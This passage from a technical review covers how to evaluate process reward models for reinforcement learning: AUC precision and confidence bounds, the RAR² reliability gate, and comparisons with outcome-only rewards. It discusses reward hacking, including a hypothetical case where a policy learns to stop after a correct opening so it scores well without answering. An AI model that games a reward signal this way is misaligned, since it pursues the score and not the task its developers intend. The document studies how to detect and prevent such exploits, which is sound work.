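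The right standard also depends on the algorithm. *PRO-CUA* (2026) used GRPO to train agents to operate a computer, with two different PRMs. One was strict, with an average reward of around 0.5, and the other was lenient, with an average above 0.7. If that gap held on the same steps, at least one of them would have an ECE of 0.1 or more, whatever the true success rate, so an ECE pass mark of 0.1 would reject it.

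The resulting policies succeeded on 36.6% and 36.8% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for a policy trained with a rule-based reward and 27.5% before training. The difference in strictness had little effect, probably because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but it could matter if the scores were used in a baseline or in GAE.

Even a change of training software can move the cut-off. Suppose a developer will accept a loss of 0.05 in true reward and expects a learning signal in 90% of updates. Under the damage relation that Arunkumar and colleagues fitted, the cut-off for an optimistic scorer's selection error would be 0.03 in their original runs but 0.10 in their replication.

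### How precisely an evaluator can measure an AUC

An AUC measured on a sample of attempts differs somewhat from the true one. For a sample with n successes and n failures, a widely used approximation of the standard error is

√{ [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n² }

A is the AUC. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random successes both score above one random failure, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random success scores above both of two random failures. With 100 successes, 100 failures and an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.034. The 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.82, so this test can't distinguish a true AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.80.

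With a cut-off of 0.75 and a sample of this size, a PRM with a true AUC of 0.72 passes about 20% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.78 fails about 18% of the time.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts at the same problem tend to have similar outcomes and scores. Suppose the 200 attempts come from 25 problems with eight attempts each, and the correlation between attempts at the same problem is 0.3. A rough correction divides the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, leaving the equivalent of about 65 independent attempts. The standard error rises to about 0.06, and the 95% interval widens to 0.63 to 0.87.

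Estimating the AUC within problems, which matters more for GRPO, also requires many problems. Suppose each problem has four successes and four failures, the average AUC is 0.75, and the true AUC varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single problem's measured AUC then has a standard deviation of about 0.24. An evaluator needs about 60 such problems, or 480 attempts, to show with 95% confidence that the average exceeds 0.70.

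A developer who uses a cut-off should apply it to the lower confidence bound, not to the estimate. The one-sided 95% bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. If the required AUC is 0.70, an estimate of 0.75 from 100 independent successes and 100 failures has a lower bound of 0.69 and fails. The same estimate from 400 of each has a lower bound of 0.72 and passes. When several attempts are at the same problem, the evaluator can resample whole problems with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the AUC each time, and use the fifth percentile as the bound.

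The final candidate also needs a fresh test set, because the highest of several measured AUCs tends to overstate that PRM's true AUC. If a developer tests ten PRMs, each with a true AUC of 0.70, on separate samples of 100 successes and 100 failures, the highest measured AUC will average about 0.76.

The lower bound accounts only for sampling error. It can't show that 0.70 was the right requirement, and it doesn't apply to attempts unlike those in the test.

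### Gates that compare a signal with its noise

Another kind of rule requires a signal to be larger than its own noise. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to each criterion in a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging an open-ended answer. A language model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The rule does not directly involve PRMs, but it is a good example of a numerical rule with a stated meaning.

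For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the judge assesses every response five times on every criterion. Let B be the variance between responses in their chance of passing a criterion, and W the average variance of repeated verdicts on one response. Averaging K verdicts divides the noise by K, so the reliability of the average is

B / (B + W/K)

In an invented example, half of the responses pass a clear criterion with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. For a vague criterion, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

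| Criterion | B | W | Variance of a single verdict | Reliability with five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Vague | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With one verdict per response, the two criteria have the same variance and seem equally informative. Repeating the verdicts shows that nearly all the variation on the vague criterion is noise, which GRPO would treat as differences in quality.

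RAR² estimates each criterion's reliability with a statistical model, because calculating it directly from 16 responses would be imprecise. It keeps a criterion if the probability that its reliability is at least one half is 0.55 or higher. A reliability of one half means that the contrast between responses is as large as the judge noise left after averaging. Some criteria are exempt from this test, including the most heavily weighted ones and those with too little evidence.

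The gate raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 46.2% to 49.7%. Removing a similar share of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%, so the gain depended on which criteria the gate removed. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the gated policy's answer for 72 of 100 health questions and the ungated policy's for 9.

Even here, the threshold needed tuning. At 0.40, the gate removed under 2% of criteria and the HealthBench score was 46.7%. At 0.70, it removed 26% and the score fell to 44.6%, worse than with no gate. How strict a threshold is also depends on the model's starting assumptions. Before any verdicts are included, a criterion has a 48% chance of passing the reliability test under the model, so a threshold of 0.55 requires only slight evidence in its favour. With three verdicts per response instead of five, the starting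 chance would be 32%, and 0.55 would be stricter. Still, the same setting worked on three benchmarks and for two policy sizes, which is better evidence than exists for any AUC cut-off.

Reliability in this sense means that a verdict is repeatable, not that it is correct. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less often than at its highest reasoning setting. A typical PRM gives the same text the same score every time, so it would pass the gate regardless of how many errors it makes.

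A gate for PRMs would have to compare the scores with something else, such as fresh rollouts. It could allow the scores for a given type of step only if the lower bound on their ordering accuracy was above 50%. This would at least exclude scores no better than chance, but nobody seems to have tested such a gate in training.

### What a PRM has to beat

A fixed pass mark also doesn't account for the alternatives. A mediocre PRM may be worth using if nothing else can provide a learning signal, but if a simple answer checker works just as well, even a good PRM may be a waste of effort.

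DeepSeek made the best-known decision against PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned mathematics and coding largely from rule-based rewards for correct answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons for abandoning PRMs early on: it is hard to define a small step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole pipeline.

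These are good practical reasons for a developer who has a reliable answer checker. "Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim, since PURE's runs with a small share of verified answers could last 500 steps without collapsing. Reward hacking also happens with rewards other than process rewards. DeepSeek saw it with a helpfulness reward model, whose scores rose while the trained model's performance on complex reasoning fell.

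In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that outcome rewards can make a separate PRM unnecessary. They asked reasoning models to find errors in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, while the best of the trained PRMs, with 72 billion parameters, had 78.3. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards, it became better at finding errors as it became better at solving problems.

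The comparison isn't quite fair to PRMs, because the reasoning models can write a long analysis before giving a verdict, and doing that for every step of every training attempt would take a lot of compute. A model that can find errors may also be unreliable at judging its own work. On one hard competition problem, QwQ-32B marked 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 of those were.

Training on outcomes doesn't always improve a model's judgement of individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether whole solutions were correct. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at that task, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. The paper suggests that the model learned to recognise wrong solutions without learning where they went wrong.

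Feng and colleagues also found that, for these two strong models, using the 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among solutions was generally no better than majority voting. None of their experiments trained a policy on PRM scores, so the results cast doubt on the need for PRMs but don't show that process rewards fail in training.

Several recent experiments favour process information. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents for data analysis and found that process rewards gave better results than outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards, the policy's outputs became less varied and the reward stopped rising after 200 steps. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, includes an experiment in which a language model checked the reasoning as well as the answer. This raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%,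 compared with checking the answer alone. The checker judged whole solutions, so process supervision doesn't necessarily require a score for every step.

The other main alternative is direct rollouts, which trained policies faster than PPO's value network did in experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues. The compute they need depends on the length of the task. Nine rollouts from each of ten prefixes make 90 continuations, which is about as much text as 45 full attempts if the prefixes stop halfway through on average. That may be practical for short mathematics problems, but rarely for an agent whose attempts run to 100,000 tokens or change files.

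The most useful comparison gives the PRM and its alternatives the same computing budget. The compute used to build, run and update the PRM could instead go to more attempts per problem with the outcome reward alone, or to rollouts at a few important steps. If outcomes can't be checked at all, the realistic alternative may be not to use reinforcement learning on that task.

### One PRM, two verdicts

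The following case is hypothetical and its numbers are illustrative. A developer trains a policy on mathematics problems with known answers, sampling eight attempts at each. The PRM estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The developer could use the PRM as a baseline, or add half of its lowest step score to the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

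| Test | Result | As a baseline | As an added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared gap between score and outcome | 0.21, against 0.24 for the average of the other seven attempts | Better than the free alternative | Says little about exploits |
| AUC within problems | 0.72, lower bound 0.68 | Not essential | Some useful signal |
| Step-ordering accuracy | 58%, lower bound 53% | Not essential | Weak |
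| Labels for the 50 highest-scoring attempts out of 5,000 | 12 stop after a correct opening, with no answer | No bias | Serious fault |
| Old prefixes rechecked after 50 updates | Scores now 0.1 too low on average | Needs an update | Harmless if uniform |
| Trial run of 100 updates | See below | No sign of harm | Accuracy falls |

The PRM is a less noisy baseline than the average of the other seven attempts, which would need about 14% more attempts to match its precision (0.24/0.21 = 1.14). The PRM is therefore worth using as a baseline if scoring the prefixes takes less compute than generating those extra attempts. The developer can defend this numerical standard because it is based on the project's own compute requirements.

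The weak step ordering doesn't matter for a baseline. In the trial, the policy reached 44% accuracy after 88 updates, compared with 100 when using outcome rewards and the group average. One pair of runs isn't enough to establish such a small gain, but nothing went wrong. The developer adopts the PRM as a baseline and plans to update it during the run.

When its score is added to the reward, the PRM fails because of the unfinished attempts. Their lowest step score averages 0.95, so they receive an average of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 without giving an answer. On a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time, a full attempt has an average lowest score of 0.5 and receives an average of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. Stopping early therefore gets a higher reward on hard problems, although unfinished attempts make up a tiny share of the original sample.

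In the trial, the average PRM score rises from 0.55 to 0.80, while accuracy on 500 held-out problems, with four attempts at each, rises from 40% to 43% and then falls to 36%. Noise could plausibly explain a drop of up to 3 points, but this one is 7. The developer rejects this use of the PRM because the trial confirms the danger.

An AUC cut-off of 0.70 would have passed both uses if applied to the estimate and failed both if applied to the lower bound. Either result would have been wrong for at least one of the uses.

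The developer could repair the added reward by giving zero to any attempt without an answer, which removes the incentive to stop early. But the policy could then write the same correct opening and add a guess, so the developer would need to audit the highest-scoring attempts under the repaired reward and do another trial run.
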